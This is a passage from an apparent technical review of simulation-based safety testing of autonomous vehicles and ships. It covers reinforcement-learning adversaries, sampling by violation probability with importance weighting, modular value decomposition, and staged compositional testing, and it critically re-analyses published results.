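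Their adversary looks for the lowest robustness, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely violation. The robustness of an "always" requirement is the smallest value over the run, but reinforcement learning maximises a sum. Corso and colleagues report that Akazaki and his co-authors used the function $\exp(-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the robustness. If an adversary receives this reward at every step, the most dangerous moment dominates the sum. For robustness values of 5, 3, 0.5 and 4, the rewards are about 0.007, 0.050, 0.607 and 0.018, so the third moment supplies almost nine-tenths of the total.

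The function keeps growing as robustness falls below zero, so the adversary continues to look for worse violations after it has found one. This helps find the worst possible outcome in the simulator, but the function does not measure how likely the disturbances are.

### Two driving networks under attack

*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) uses an actor-critic adversary to compare two neural networks that follow the car ahead on a motorway. One network learned by imitating a driver, and the other by reinforcement learning. Both are meant to stay two seconds behind the leading car. The adversary controls that car by setting its acceleration every 0.04 seconds.

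The adversary earns the inverse of the time gap at each step, up to 100. The reward contains no probabilities. Kuutti and his co-authors instead kept the driving plausible by limiting the leading car's acceleration to between −6 and 2 m/s² and its speed to a fixed range. They also did not alter the tested car's measurements, so sensor errors could not explain a collision.

For each network and speed range, they trained five adversaries for 2,500 runs each. A run lasted five minutes unless the cars collided.

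| Leading car's speed (m/s) | Imitation network: collisions per 2,500 runs | Imitation network: runs before first collision | Reinforcement-learning network: collisions per 2,500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | 486.6 | 563 | 0 |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | 579 | 2.0 |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | 245 | 0 |
| 17–35 | 315.2 | 1,031 | 1.2 |

The imitation network had 11,227 collisions in 50,000 runs, and the reinforcement-learning network had 16 in the same number of runs. Earlier ten-hour tests with hand-written manoeuvres had produced no collisions for either network. The imitation network had looked safer in those tests, because its smallest time gap was 1.74 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the reinforcement-learning network.

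Kuutti and colleagues present this as a clear advantage over manual testing. The ranking of the two networks is convincing, but the adversary had far more testing time. Ten hours allows 120 five-minute runs, and even in the easiest speed range, the adversary needed about 245 runs, or 20 hours, to cause its first collision with the imitation network. An adversary limited to ten hours would probably have found nothing either. The experiment shows what an adversary can find in thousands of simulated hours, but showing how much of that came from learning would require a manual or random test of equal length.

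### Adversaries with a memory

All these networks need a description of the current situation, but a simulator may supply only part of it. A *recurrent* network carries information from one step to the next, so its choices can depend on all its inputs so far. Corso and colleagues describe a version for simulators that reveal no state after the start. Its only inputs are the initial state and its own previous disturbance, so its memory must substitute for the missing state. Unlike a search tree, it can be applied to new starting situations.

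Sitorus and colleagues tested whether memory helps in their ship simulation. Their adversary controls two ships that travel near a third, which carries the collision-avoidance program under test. It steers each ship only by setting points on its route. When a ship comes within 300 metres of its next point, the adversary sets another by choosing a turn of up to 30 degrees and a distance. It can do this up to five times per ship. This limit prevents wild zigzags and reduces a long voyage to at most ten decisions, which makes learning easier.

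The adversary earns 0 for a violation, and if a run ends without one, it loses an amount that grows with the miss distance. During the run, it also earns reward for aiming at a point where it could intercept the tested ship and loses reward for abrupt changes in its turns. This last penalty has the form of a log-probability, but the researchers chose the bell curve behind it rather than deriving it from shipping records. The collisions may therefore look plausible, but the reward can't be used to estimate how likely they are.

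The researchers trained recurrent PPO, ordinary PPO and SAC five times each, for 10 million decisions per run. Each score is the number of collisions in 100 traffic situations.

| Learner | Scores in five training runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 68, 64, 65, 68, 69 | 66.8 | 2.2 |
| PPO | 58, 68, 66, 63, 71 | 65.2 | 5.0 |
| SAC | 54, 57, 51, 43, 54 | 51.8 | 5.4 |

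The two kinds of PPO differ by 1.6 collisions on average, with a standard error of about 2.4, so the difference could easily be chance. The scores therefore support a weaker claim than Sitorus and colleagues' conclusion that the recurrent structure appears particularly beneficial. Recurrent PPO did give more consistent results, although five training runs are few for judging consistency. The difference may be small because the adversary already observed every ship's position, heading and speed, which may be most of what it needed.

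Both kinds of PPO clearly did better than SAC, even though SAC updated its networks about 40 times as often. In one situation, SAC found a collision that both kinds of PPO missed. The tested ship was much faster than the others, and only a wide turn could intercept it. In at least two of the 100 situations, the adversary's ships were too slow or too badly placed to reach the tested ship, so a perfect score was impossible.

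The adversaries had trained on the same 100 situations used to score them, so the scores do not show how well they would handle new traffic. The program under test was also an easy target because it reacts to only one ship at a time, always with half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard. Sitorus and colleagues knew of this weakness in advance. When they made the program turn to port instead, the score of one trained adversary fell from 68 to 19.

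### How training goes wrong

The most basic problem is *sparse reward*. In the left turn with four other cars, an adversary that starts with random disturbances and earns reward only for collisions goes through about 900 runs, on average, without any reward to guide it toward one. The log-probability term makes this worse. If all safe runs get the same final reward, the run without disturbances has the highest total, so the adversary learns to avoid disturbances before it has ever caused a crash.

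A miss distance helps because it ranks the safe runs, but it cannot guarantee progress. Kuutti and his co-authors gave their adversary a reward at every step, and it still caused no collisions with the reinforcement-learning network in 25,000 runs across the two speed ranges that stopped at 30 m/s. In the range from 17 to 30 m/s, the smallest time gap stayed close to two seconds throughout, so the adversary had little variation to learn from.

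Corso and colleagues report in their survey that go-explore has been effective on problems with long runs that are hard to explore and offer no extra rewards to guide the learner. It first finds promising runs with tree search, which does not depend on a network that has not yet received any reward. It then trains a neural network on those runs to get a more robust policy.

A reward at every step can also teach the adversary the wrong behaviour. In the motorway simulation, keeping a steady gap of two seconds gives a reward of 0.5 per step, or 3,750 over a full run of 7,500 steps. A collision adds at most 100 and ends the run. Without discounting, an adversary that crashed after one minute would give up about 3,000 in later reward. Kuutti and his co-authors used $\gamma = 0.99$, which reduces the value of following at two seconds forever to about 50, so a collision is worth more. This suits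 their reward, but in adaptive stress testing the same discount would distort the probabilities.

An adversary can also score highly by finding the same violation repeatedly. Kuutti and colleagues found that each trained adversary settled on a single way to cause collisions. One alternately sped up and slowed down until the car behind was accelerating hard, then braked as hard as it could. Another slowed right down, accelerated back to top speed, and braked while the follower was rushing to catch up. Both exploited the same flaw. The imitation network accelerates whenever the gap is above two seconds, even if the car ahead is already braking. The 11,227 collisions may therefore represent only a few distinct faults.

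Adaptive stress testing encourages this narrowing because its reward is highest for the most likely violation. An adversary that has found a good route to a collision gains more by refining it than by exploring another. Kuutti and colleagues recommend combining several training runs, because different runs converged on different behaviour. Starting from many situations also helps, as in the ACAS X study.

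Finally, training can be *unstable*: the same settings can produce quite different adversaries. In the ship simulation, ordinary PPO scored anywhere from 58 to 71. Recurrent PPO led by ten collisions in the first training run, but most of that lead disappeared when the results of five runs were averaged. A tester who trains only once may mistake a lucky run for a better method, or conclude that a system is safe because the adversary was poor. Repeating the training would help, but a single run took about five days or more on 64 processor cores, so Sitorus and colleagues stopped at five per learner.

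### Too many joint choices

With four other cars in the left turn and seven choices for each car, a single adversary has $7^4 = 2{,}401$ joint choices at every step. A deep Q-network would need an output for each joint choice, and a fifth car would raise the number to 16,807. The network needs examples to learn each output, but most joint choices would rarely occur in training.

Tree search with seeds avoids listing the joint choices, but it still has to sample the right one. With the ACAS X settings, it would try about 320 seeds for the first step in 2,000 runs. All four cars are undisturbed with probability $0.976^4$, or about 0.91, so only about 30 of those seeds would disturb any car. Suppose a collision requires medium speed-ups by two particular cars at that step, with the other two undisturbed. A seed produces this combination with probability $0.01^2 \times 0.976^2$, so the search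 would need about 10,500 seeds on average to produce it once.

A policy network can avoid the long list by choosing a disturbance for each car separately, which takes only $4 \times 7 = 28$ outputs. The ship adversary similarly chooses a turn and a distance for each ship. But all the cars still share one reward. If one car causes a collision while the other three do something irrelevant, training makes all four disturbances more probable, and it takes many more runs to work out which one mattered.

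Sitorus and colleagues had a related problem with only two ships. Their network always outputs a new point for both ships, even when only one is ready to use it, so training could associate an unused point with the outcome. They added an input indicating which ship is active. The network can use this input to learn which of its choices have no effect, but the input cannot separate the contributions of several vehicles that all moved.

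## Dividing the search by surrounding vehicle and combining the results

In a left turn with five cars, the self-driving car can be paired with each of the four other vehicles. Corso and colleagues solve each pair separately and then combine the results, so no learner handles all 2,401 joint disturbances. Each module holds the violation probabilities $v(s)$ for one pair. A sampling rule turns the combined values into a probability for each disturbance, and runs of the full scene correct errors the division causes.

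Corso and colleagues want to sample from all the collisions, each in proportion to its probability. If one collision is three times as likely as another under the disturbance model, it should appear three times as often in the sample. In adaptive stress testing, by contrast, an adversary gains by returning to the most likely collision it has found.

### From violation probabilities to disturbances

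A tester could get such a sample by making random runs and discarding the safe ones, but with four other cars that would take about 900 runs per collision. The sampling rule produces the same sample without discarding any runs, if the tester knows $v(s)$.

Suppose that the scene is in state $s$ and that the run will end in a violation. The probability that the next disturbance is $x$ then follows from Bayes' rule. It is the ordinary probability of $x$, times the probability of a violation after $x$, divided by the probability of a violation from $s$:

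$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $x$. Since $v(s)$ is the sum of $p(x \mid s)\,v(s')$ over all disturbances, these probabilities add up to 1.

Take a state with three possible disturbances:

| Disturbance | $p(x \mid s)$ | $v(s')$ | Product | $\pi(x \mid s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.000989 | 20% |
| Medium speed-up | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.003000 | 61% |
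| Major speed-up | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.000900 | 18% |

The products add up to $v(s) = 0.004889$. The rule picks the medium speed-up 61 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in a random run. The major speed-up is the most dangerous disturbance, and an adversary that maximised only the chance of a crash would always choose it. The rule picks it less often than the medium speed-up because the major speed-up is ten times rarer.

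The proof that whole runs come out in the right proportions takes one line. For a run $\tau$ that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and ends in a violation, the rule gives the probability

$$\frac{p(x_1 \mid s_0)\, v(s_1)}{v(s_0)} \times \frac{p(x_2 \mid s_1)\, v(s_2)}{v(s_1)} \times \cdots \times \frac{p(x_N \mid s_{N-1})\, v(s_N)}{v(s_{N-1})} = p(\tau)\,\frac{v(s_N)}{v(s_0)} = \frac{p(\tau)}{v(s_0)}.$$

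The step probabilities multiply to $p(\tau)$, the run's probability under the disturbance model. Every value between the first and the last cancels because it appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and $v(s_N) = 1$ because the run has ended in a violation. The rule therefore divides the ordinary probability of every violation from the same start by the same number, the value of the starting state, so their relative probabilities don't change. A safe run ends in a state with value 0, so with exact values, every run from a start where a violation is possible would end in a violation.

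The proof assumes that the state contains everything that affects the next disturbance and the next state (the *Markov* assumption), and that the simulator is deterministic apart from the disturbances. If the tested car made random choices of its own, the rule would have to use the average of $v(s')$ over the possible next states, and some runs would end safely even with exact values.

### Importance sampling

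The rule makes collisions far more common than they would be under the disturbance model, so the share of runs that end in a collision overestimates the violation probability. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each violation by its *likelihood ratio*, which is its probability under the disturbance model divided by its probability under the rule. A collision that the rule makes 50 times more likely counts as one-fiftieth of a collision. The average weight over all runs, with safe runs counting as 0, estimates the violation probability.

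At each step of the sampling rule, the likelihood ratio is $p(x \mid s)/\pi(x \mid s) = v(s)/v(s')$. In the example above, it is about 4.9 for no disturbance, 0.016 for the medium speed-up and 0.005 for the major one. Over a complete run, the ratios multiply to exactly $v(s_0)$, the violation probability, so every run gives the same answer and one would be enough. The tester needs $v$ to apply the rule exactly, but approximate values are still useful because the closer they are to the true ones, the less the weights vary from run to run.

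Poor values do not bias the weighted average, because the weights depend only on $p$ and on the probabilities that the search used. The exception is a state whose value is wrongly zero. The rule never picks a disturbance that leads to that state, so the sample and the estimate both omit any violation beyond it.

An error that multiplies every value by the same factor also doesn't affect the choice of disturbance, because the factor cancels when the products are rescaled to add up to 1. The sampler therefore needs only the correct ratios between the values of neighbouring states.

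### Solving one pair

*Dynamic programming* calculates $v(s)$ by working backwards from the collisions. Corso and colleagues give each car 900 states (15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes, and a turn signal that is on or off), so the table for a pair of cars has 810,000 entries. The calculation holds fixed the entries where a run has ended and replaces each of the others with the sum of $p(x \mid s)\,v(s')$ over the seven disturbances. After one pass, states one step before a collision have positive values. Further passes extend positive values to earlier states, and the calculation stops when the values no longer change.

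The calculation starts from the collisions, so sparse reward is not a problem within a pair, but the simulator must be able to start from any chosen state. Simulating each of the seven disturbances once from every table entry takes about 5.7 million steps, and later passes over the table need only arithmetic. Because the next states don't depend on the disturbance probabilities, a tester who stores these states can recalculate the table for different probabilities without running the simulator again.

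Real positions and speeds fall between the grid values, so the method estimates $v(s')$ as a weighted average of nearby entries. The grid is coarse compared with the effect of a single disturbance. A medium speed-up adds 1.5 m/s² for 0.18 seconds, which changes a car's speed by 0.27 m/s. If the grid covered speeds from 0 to 29 m/s, the speed that the simulated drivers aim for, neighbouring values would be about 2 m/s apart. A single disturbance would then change the weights in the average only slightly, and repeated averaging assigns probability to transitions between states that no run connects.

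### Combining the modules

For any state of the full scene, each module looks up its own pair and returns a violation probability. The fusion function turns these numbers into one estimate for the scene, and the sampling rule uses the estimate in place of $v$. The survey by Corso and colleagues mentions the mean, the maximum and the minimum as simple choices. Suppose that the module for car A gives 0.10 and the module for car B gives 0.05:

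| Fusion function | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(0.10, 0.05) | 0.10 |
| Mean | (0.10 + 0.05) / 2 | 0.075 |
| Independence | 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) | 0.145 |

Taking the maximum assumes that the scene is as dangerous as its worst pair. The last row assumes that hitting A and hitting B are independent, so the tested car avoids both with probability 0.90 × 0.95. The mean is lower than the larger module value, so it is a poor estimate of the violation probability. However, it leads to the same choice of disturbances as the sum, because halving every value doesn't affect the sampling rule.

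The choice between the maximum and the mean affects which disturbances the search favours. Suppose that a disturbance would raise car B's value from 0.05 to 0.09 and leave car A's at 0.10. The maximum would stay at 0.10, so a search that uses it would be no more likely to pick the disturbance. The mean would rise from 0.075 to 0.095, so a search that uses it would pick the disturbance somewhat more often than the disturbance model alone would. Under the maximum, an increase in the less dangerous car's value has no effect on the search until that car becomes the more dangerous one.

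*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018) describes the corresponding choice for a car avoiding pedestrians. Each module estimates how well things will go with one pedestrian, and the car either adds up these estimates or acts on the lowest. Acting on the lowest is more cautious, because one pedestrian's safety cannot offset the danger to another. An adversary has the opposite goal, so its equivalent is to act on the highest violation probability.

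Simple fusion functions cannot find a violation that takes two other cars to cause. Suppose car A speeds up while the self-driving car is turning, and the self-driving car brakes and stops halfway across, where car B hits it. If only A is present, the self-driving car brakes and A passes in front of it. If only B is present, the self-driving car never brakes and clears the junction in time. Both modules therefore give 0. The maximum and the mean are then 0, and so is the independence formula, $1 - (1 \times 1) = 0$, so the sampling rule would never steer the search towards this collision, even if its true probability is 0.02.

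Modules can also make a scene look too dangerous, because one car may prevent a collision with another. If the self-driving car is already waiting for B, it will not turn in front of A, yet A's module still includes the risk of that turn. The published collision rates suggest that this matters in the left turn. Random runs with one other car had a collision rate of 0.8 per cent. Four independent risks of that size would give about 3.2 per cent, but the rate with four other cars was nearly 30 times lower. The comparison is rough because the cars start from different positions in the two scenes, but the extra cars did not add risk as they would if the risks were independent.

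### Correcting the combination with full runs

Corso and colleagues therefore learn how to combine the modules. They adapt a method from Rajendran, Khapra and colleagues (2015), in *Attend, Adapt and Transfer*, which reuses solutions to old tasks in a new one. That method was designed to draw on different solutions in different situations, and to avoid relying on an old solution where it would slow learning down. In the left turn, the old solutions are the pair modules, and the estimate for the scene is

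$$\tilde v = w_0 v_{\text{base}} + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_m v_m.$$

Here $m$ is the number of modules, and $v_i$ is the value from module $i$, which takes only its own pair as input. The *base network* $v_{\text{base}}$ is a small neural network that takes all the cars as input and learns its own estimate from scratch. A second network outputs the *attention weights* $w_0, \dots, w_m$, which are positive, add up to 1 and change with the state. When car A is close and the others are far away, most of the weight can go to A's module.

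Because the weights add up to 1, the estimate is an average and cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. With module values of 0.10 and 0.05, the modules alone cannot reach the 0.145 that independence gives. If the base network gives 0.40 and the weights are 0.7 for the base network, 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, the estimate is 0.28 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.305. In the collision that requires both A and B, the two modules contribute nothing, so the whole estimate comes from the base network, and finding such violations depends on this one undivided part of the method.

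Training uses runs of the full scene, in which the sampling rule chooses disturbances using the current estimate $\tilde v$. For every state visited, the program calculates a target, which is 0 if the run ended safely. If the run ended in a collision, the target is the likelihood ratio for the rest of the run. For example, if the search made the rest of the run 50 times more likely than it would normally be, the target is 0.02. The targets average out to the true $v(s)$. The program then adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between $\tilde v(s)$ and the targets, and repeats with new runs. As the estimate improves, more runs end in collisions, which gives the networks more to learn from.

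This kind of training is least effective where the modules' estimates give no sign of a collision. If the estimate is equally low after every disturbance, the sampling rule reduces to the disturbance model, and the search finds the two-car collision no more often than random runs would. Squared error also gives too little weight to mistakes in small estimates. Estimating 0.01 where the truth is 0.001 adds 0.000081 to the error, while estimating 0.4 where the truth is 0.5 adds 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. But the sampling rule depends on ratios, and the first estimate is ten times too high. Training therefore mostly corrects estimates in states close to a collision, although the early steps, where $v$ is small, determine whether the run reaches those states.

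The survey by Corso and colleagues sets out another correction. It starts with a simple fusion function $F$ and adds a learned term $\delta$:

$$\tilde v = F(v_1, \dots, v_m) + \delta.$$

The additive term $\delta$ comes from Bouton and colleagues. The survey credits it to the left-turn study, but that study used attention weights. Bouton and colleagues took the idea from engineering design, where a model of a structure that needs little computation, plus a learned correction, can replace one that needs much more. They keep the modules fixed while a neural network learns $\delta$. The network only has to learn to output zero if the modules are already right, but if they are useless, learning the correction is as hard as learning the whole problem.

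An additive term $\delta$ can raise the estimate above every module's output, or lower it below them, without a separate base network. For example, if two modules give 0 and the true value is 0.02, $\delta$ has to be 0.02. But the formula doesn't keep the sum between 0 and 1, and a negative sum would give a disturbance a negative probability. A tester who uses this correction for sampling has to set a small positive minimum for the result. The attention version doesn't have this problem, because its base network outputs a number between 0 and 1.

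### Modules that assume control of the future

Earlier research on modular reinforcement learning identified a more general problem with adding up values. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) shows that when an arbitrator sums the modules' values, the combined behaviour is optimal if each module learns with a method called *Sarsa*, but not if each uses Q-learning, the standard update described earlier.

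Q-learning calculates the value of the next state as if the module's own best action will follow, while Sarsa uses the action that the arbitrator actually takes. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) explains that a module does not control the next action, so a value based on its own best action may assume an action that is never taken.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that adding the modules' values can leave an agent stuck. Its example has two goals, either of which ends the run, and it carries over to testing. Suppose an adversary can disturb one car per step and can cause an immediate collision with either car A or car B. Each collision earns 1, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Each module gives doing nothing a value of 0.9, calculated as if a collision with its own car will come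 next, so the sum is 1.8. Disturbing A is worth 1 in A's module but 0 in B's, because the run ends, so the sum is only 1. The adversary therefore does nothing, and it repeats this at every step because the choice stays the same. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an *attractor*. Their remedies include heavier discounting, which would distort the probabilities in a search for likely violations.

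The violation probabilities in the left turn avoid this fault because each module calculates its values using fixed disturbance probabilities, without assuming that later disturbances will be chosen well. Laroche and colleagues prove that when modules evaluate uniformly random actions, their values add up to the value of the whole problem under the same random actions. The same argument works for any fixed disturbance model. This approach has a drawback for an agent pursuing a goal, because evaluating situations as if it will act at random makes the agent avoid dangers it could easily handle. The approach is right for a tester, however, because $v(s)$ is defined as the chance of a violation when disturbances follow the disturbance model.

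Addition seems a natural fusion function if each module's collision probability refers to the full scene. A run ends at the first collision, so apart from simultaneous collisions, the probability of a violation is the sum of the probabilities of hitting A, B, and each of the other cars. But Laroche and colleagues assume that a module's next state depends only on its current state and the chosen action. The left turn breaks this assumption, because when the tested car brakes for B, its position relative to A changes in a way that A's module cannot predict. A fixed disturbance model solves the problem of control, but the modules still lack information about the other cars.

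### Modules on different scales

Adding values also requires that they share a scale. Simpkins and Isbell demonstrate this with a simulated rabbit that has one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's reward by ten, its values outweighed the food module's in the sum, and the rabbit's behaviour became worse, although each module on its own still preferred the same actions.

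This cannot be fixed by finding a cleverer formula. Simpkins and Isbell recount a result from 2006 by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, who applied Arrow's theorem about voting to modules. A rule for choosing between three or more actions cannot satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of modules.
- If every module prefers one action, it picks that action.
- Its choice between two actions does not depend on what other actions are available.
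- Rescaling a module's values does not change its choice.
- No single module always gets its way.

The usual sum does not satisfy the fourth condition. Simpkins and Isbell instead train an arbitrator that decides which module to follow in each state, using a separate reward for the rabbit's overall success. With the arbitrator, multiplying the wolf module's reward by ten made no difference, but this method requires someone to write the extra reward.

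Violation probabilities do not need the fourth condition, because they all measure the chance of a collision on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplying one module's values by ten would make them wrong. Miss distances have no fixed scale, so a module that measures in feet outweighs one that measures in metres. Modules that estimate probabilities must still be accurate, since an estimate of 0.10 when the true value is 0.01 distorts the sum just as a rescaled reward does. The attention weights can reduce an inaccurate module's influence because they are trained on collisions in the full scene. These collisions serve the same purpose as the arbitrator's separate reward, but the requirement already defines them, so the tester does not have to design a reward.

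### How well it found collisions

Corso and colleagues compared their method with random runs, uniform sampling over the disturbances, and the cross-entropy method, which they used to adjust the disturbance probabilities. With one other car, their method needed only one pair table, so there were no results to combine. With four other cars, it used four modules and the attention network.

| Method | Collision rate, one other car | Log-likelihood | Collision rate, four other cars | Log-likelihood |
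|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 0.008 | −0.311 | 0.0011 | −0.437 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.009 | −0.452 | 0.0027 | −0.436 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.050 | −5.291 | 0.033 | −7.374 |
| Violation probabilities | 0.167 | −0.656 | 0.222 | −0.947 |

The log-likelihoods cover only the runs that ended in a collision. They appear to be averages per disturbance, because choosing uniformly among the seven disturbances gives an average of −5.27, which almost exactly matches the reported figure. A ten-step run with one medium speed-up averages −0.48, and one with two major speed-ups averages −1.40. The collisions the new method found with one other car are therefore about as unusual as a run with slightly more than one medium disturbance in ten steps.

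With four other cars, the new method caused about 200 times as many collisions per run as random testing and 82 times as many as cross-entropy. It caused 3.3 times as many as uniform sampling with one other car and 6.7 times as many with four. Corso and colleagues claim an increase of one to two orders of magnitude over the importance-sampling baselines, which holds for cross-entropy but not for uniform sampling. The new method's main advantage over uniform sampling is that the collisions it finds are plausible.

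Cross-entropy was a weak baseline in this setting. According to the survey by Corso and colleagues, it may not converge if no run in a batch ends in a violation, and a common remedy is to start with an easier threshold and gradually tighten it. With four other cars, a batch of 100 random runs would contain no collision about 90 per cent of the time.

The sampler was also inexact. With exact values, nearly every run should have ended in a collision if one was possible from its starting position, but about four in five ended safely. The log-likelihoods of the collisions should also have matched those from random runs, since both would be samples from the same distribution. They were clearly lower in both scenes, so the search produced too many of the less likely collisions. In the scene with one other car, part of this gap may come from the varied starting positions, because random runs crash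 mostly from dangerous starts, while the rule also steers runs towards a crash from starts where one is rare. The likelihood ratios could correct for the remaining distortion, but Corso and colleagues left estimating the overall violation probability to future work.

Sampling error cannot explain the differences in collision rate. The paper mentions 1,000 runs per rate, which would mean about one collision for random testing with four other cars, but the reported error margins imply about 10,000 runs in that scene. With either number of runs, the collision rate of 0.222 is far above the others.

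### How much of the gain came from dividing the search

The study does not compare its method with an undivided reinforcement learner. Its results show that learned violation probabilities did better than three sampling methods without a learned model of the state, but not that four modules did better than one adversary would with the same number of simulations. The study also did not test the modules with a simple fusion function, or the base network alone, so the 22 per cent collision rate might come mostly from the modules, mostly from the full runs, or from both.

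Bouton and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They made comparisons of this kind, but for control rather than testing. In one task, a commissioner sets the share of fish that each of ten boats may catch. With four options per boat, there are about a million joint choices. Each learner was limited to 160,000 simulated samples.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every boat always catches 30 per cent | 12.47 |
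| Modules added together | 12.62 |
| One network per boat, trained on the full problem | 13.7 |
| Modules with a learned correction | 13.9 |

The modules alone hardly improved on the fixed rule, so almost all of the gain came from the correction. The corrected version did slightly better than the networks trained on the full problem, which were already split by boat because a single network could not handle the joint choices. In Bouton and colleagues' second task, a car had to pass a crosswalk with up to ten pedestrians, some hidden behind an obstacle. They report that corrected modules did better than one network trained on the full problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) later used a similar division to drive through intersections and also reported better results than ordinary reinforcement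 learning. These studies make it plausible that dividing the left turn helped, but combining the modules is easier for a driver that learns to avoid every pedestrian than for an adversary looking for rare interactions.

The collision rates in the left turn also exclude the full runs used for training, and the paper does not report how many there were. This probably matters less than it seems. With four other cars, a million random runs would yield about 1,100 collisions, and the trained sampler produces that many in about 5,000 runs. Even a million training runs would therefore be worthwhile for a tester who wants several thousand collisions, but not for one who needs a handful, since uniform sampling finds a collision every 30 runs without training.

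To keep the number of choices manageable, Corso and colleagues let the adversary disturb only one car at each step. With four cars and seven disturbances for each, the adversary has 28 choices, four of which are the same choice to disturb nobody. The restriction excludes few collisions outright, because the search can still disturb two cars 0.18 seconds apart, but it does change their probabilities. If each car followed the disturbance model independently, two or more cars would be disturbed at the same step in about 6 per cent of 19-step runs. The restricted model assigns those runs zero probability.

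The tested car made the problem easier because it followed a short set of fixed rules, behaved deterministically and carried no memory from one step to the next, so the two assumptions behind the sampling rule held by design. The other cars used the same driving rules. Corso and colleagues chose the disturbance probabilities by hand, so "relatively likely" in their results means likely under those invented values.

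### When the tested system has a hidden memory

Most real driving software stores information from earlier time steps. A tracker smooths past measurements, and a planner may keep following a decision it made a second ago. The same visible state $s$ can then lead to different outcomes depending on what happened earlier, so there is no single correct $v(s)$.

Suppose the tested car ignores the turn signals of any driver who has already signalled falsely. Two runs reach the same positions, speeds and signals, but only one contained an earlier false signal. A false signal at this point would cause a collision with probability 0.2 in the run without the earlier one, and 0 in the other. If the simulator resets the car's memory before calculating each table entry, the table contains 0.2 for both. The search will then keep choosing false signals after they have stopped working, and many of its runs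 will end without a collision.

An error in the other direction is more serious. If the tracker has settled on a wrong speed for another car, a collision might be likely in a state that is harmless after a reset. The table would give that state a value near zero, so the sampling rule would tend to avoid it. Full runs can correct this only in part, because the base network's input is also limited to the visible state, so it learns an average over the memories that occurred in training.

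The collisions that the search finds are still real violations in the simulator, since the actual system produced them. The likelihood ratios also remain valid if the disturbance probabilities don't depend on the hidden memory. But the tester loses much of the efficiency and the guarantee that violations appear in the right proportions.

A tester can in principle restore the Markov assumption by identifying each state by its history of disturbances, as the tree search for ACAS X did with seeds. Dynamic programming is then infeasible, because ten steps with one other car already have 282 million possible histories. A tester who uses a recurrent network instead gives up the backward calculation and has to learn from runs again.

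A tester can at least check for this problem by bringing the simulation to the same visible state through two different sequences of events, applying the same disturbances from there, and comparing what the tested car does. If the car behaves differently, its behaviour depends on information that the modules don't have.

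## Dividing the search by stage or component, and reusing trained adversaries

Dividing the left turn by vehicle works best when one other car is enough to cause a collision. Other test problems are better handled by dividing a long run into stages, or by separating one component of the system under test from the rest. In each case, some condition has to hold where the parts meet, and the search can miss violations that occur only when that condition is broken.

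### Cutting a run into stages

*Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) divides a drive into stages, tests each stage separately and joins the results. In the first case study, one car follows another along a straight road to an intersection, where the leading car turns left, goes straight on or turns right with equal probability. The distance between the cars must stay between 5 and 15 metres. The following car estimates this distance from camera images, and a box near the road after the intersection can mislead it. Of the nine possible box colours, only black does so, because the car can mistake a black box for the leading car, which is also black.

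The method has four steps:

1. Simulate the first stage repeatedly from random starting positions, and save the state in which each run ends.
2. Stop when further runs hardly change the standard error of the average end state.
3. Start each later stage from the saved end states of the stage before it.
4. Stop at the first violation in any stage, or continue until every stage has settled and calculate a probability for the whole drive.

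An undivided search repeats the straight section of road before every turn. In one experiment, the staged search ran that section 76 times and reused the saved end states for all three directions. Each later stage starts from a state that an earlier run reached, so a violation found there is part of a complete run from the beginning. Starting positions invented by the tester would not guarantee this.

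A tester can join the results only if the requirement is *memoryless*, meaning that a program can check each moment without knowing what came before. The distance rule is memoryless, but the Mario Kart rule that a driver must return to the track within 60 time steps is not. If a driver leaves the track 40 steps before the end of one stage and returns 40 steps into the next, neither stage contains a violation, but the whole run does. The tester could fix this by adding a count of the steps spent off the track to the saved state.

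The saved state also has to include everything that affects the next stage. Yalcinkaya and colleagues describe each end state by six numbers, the positions and orientations of the two cars. These leave out the cars' speeds and the accumulated past errors that the steering controller partly responds to. If a simulator restarts from those six numbers alone, the search will miss any violation caused by a car arriving too fast.

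To estimate the share of clean runs for the whole drive, the method multiplies the share for the straight road by the average share for the three directions: $1.00 \times (0.91 + 0.90 + 0.88)/3 \approx 0.90$.

| Method | Runs | Average steps per run | Total steps | Estimated share of clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 383 | 778 | 298,000 | 0.90 |
| Undivided | 639 | 1,796 | 1,148,000 | 0.88 |

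The staged method used 3.85 times fewer simulation steps and took about two hours instead of six, but its estimate is less precise. If the runs are independent, the standard error is about 0.021 for the staged estimate and 0.013 for the undivided one. To match that precision, the staged method would need about 2.6 times as many runs, and would then use about 1.5 times fewer steps than the undivided method. The precision differs because both methods stop when the cars' end positions settle, not when the share of clean runs is known to a given precision. Undivided runs end on three different roads, so their end positions probably vary more and take longer to settle.

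The comparison is fairer when the aim is to find one violation, because both methods stop at the first one they find. Over ten random seeds, the staged search reduced the average number of simulation steps by more than half.

In the second case study, the cars first have to pass either a wall that blocks half the road or three oil barrels. The undivided method reached its limit of 100 runs before settling. The staged method also showed that the problem was at the wall, where 63 per cent of runs were clean, compared with 94 per cent at the barrels.

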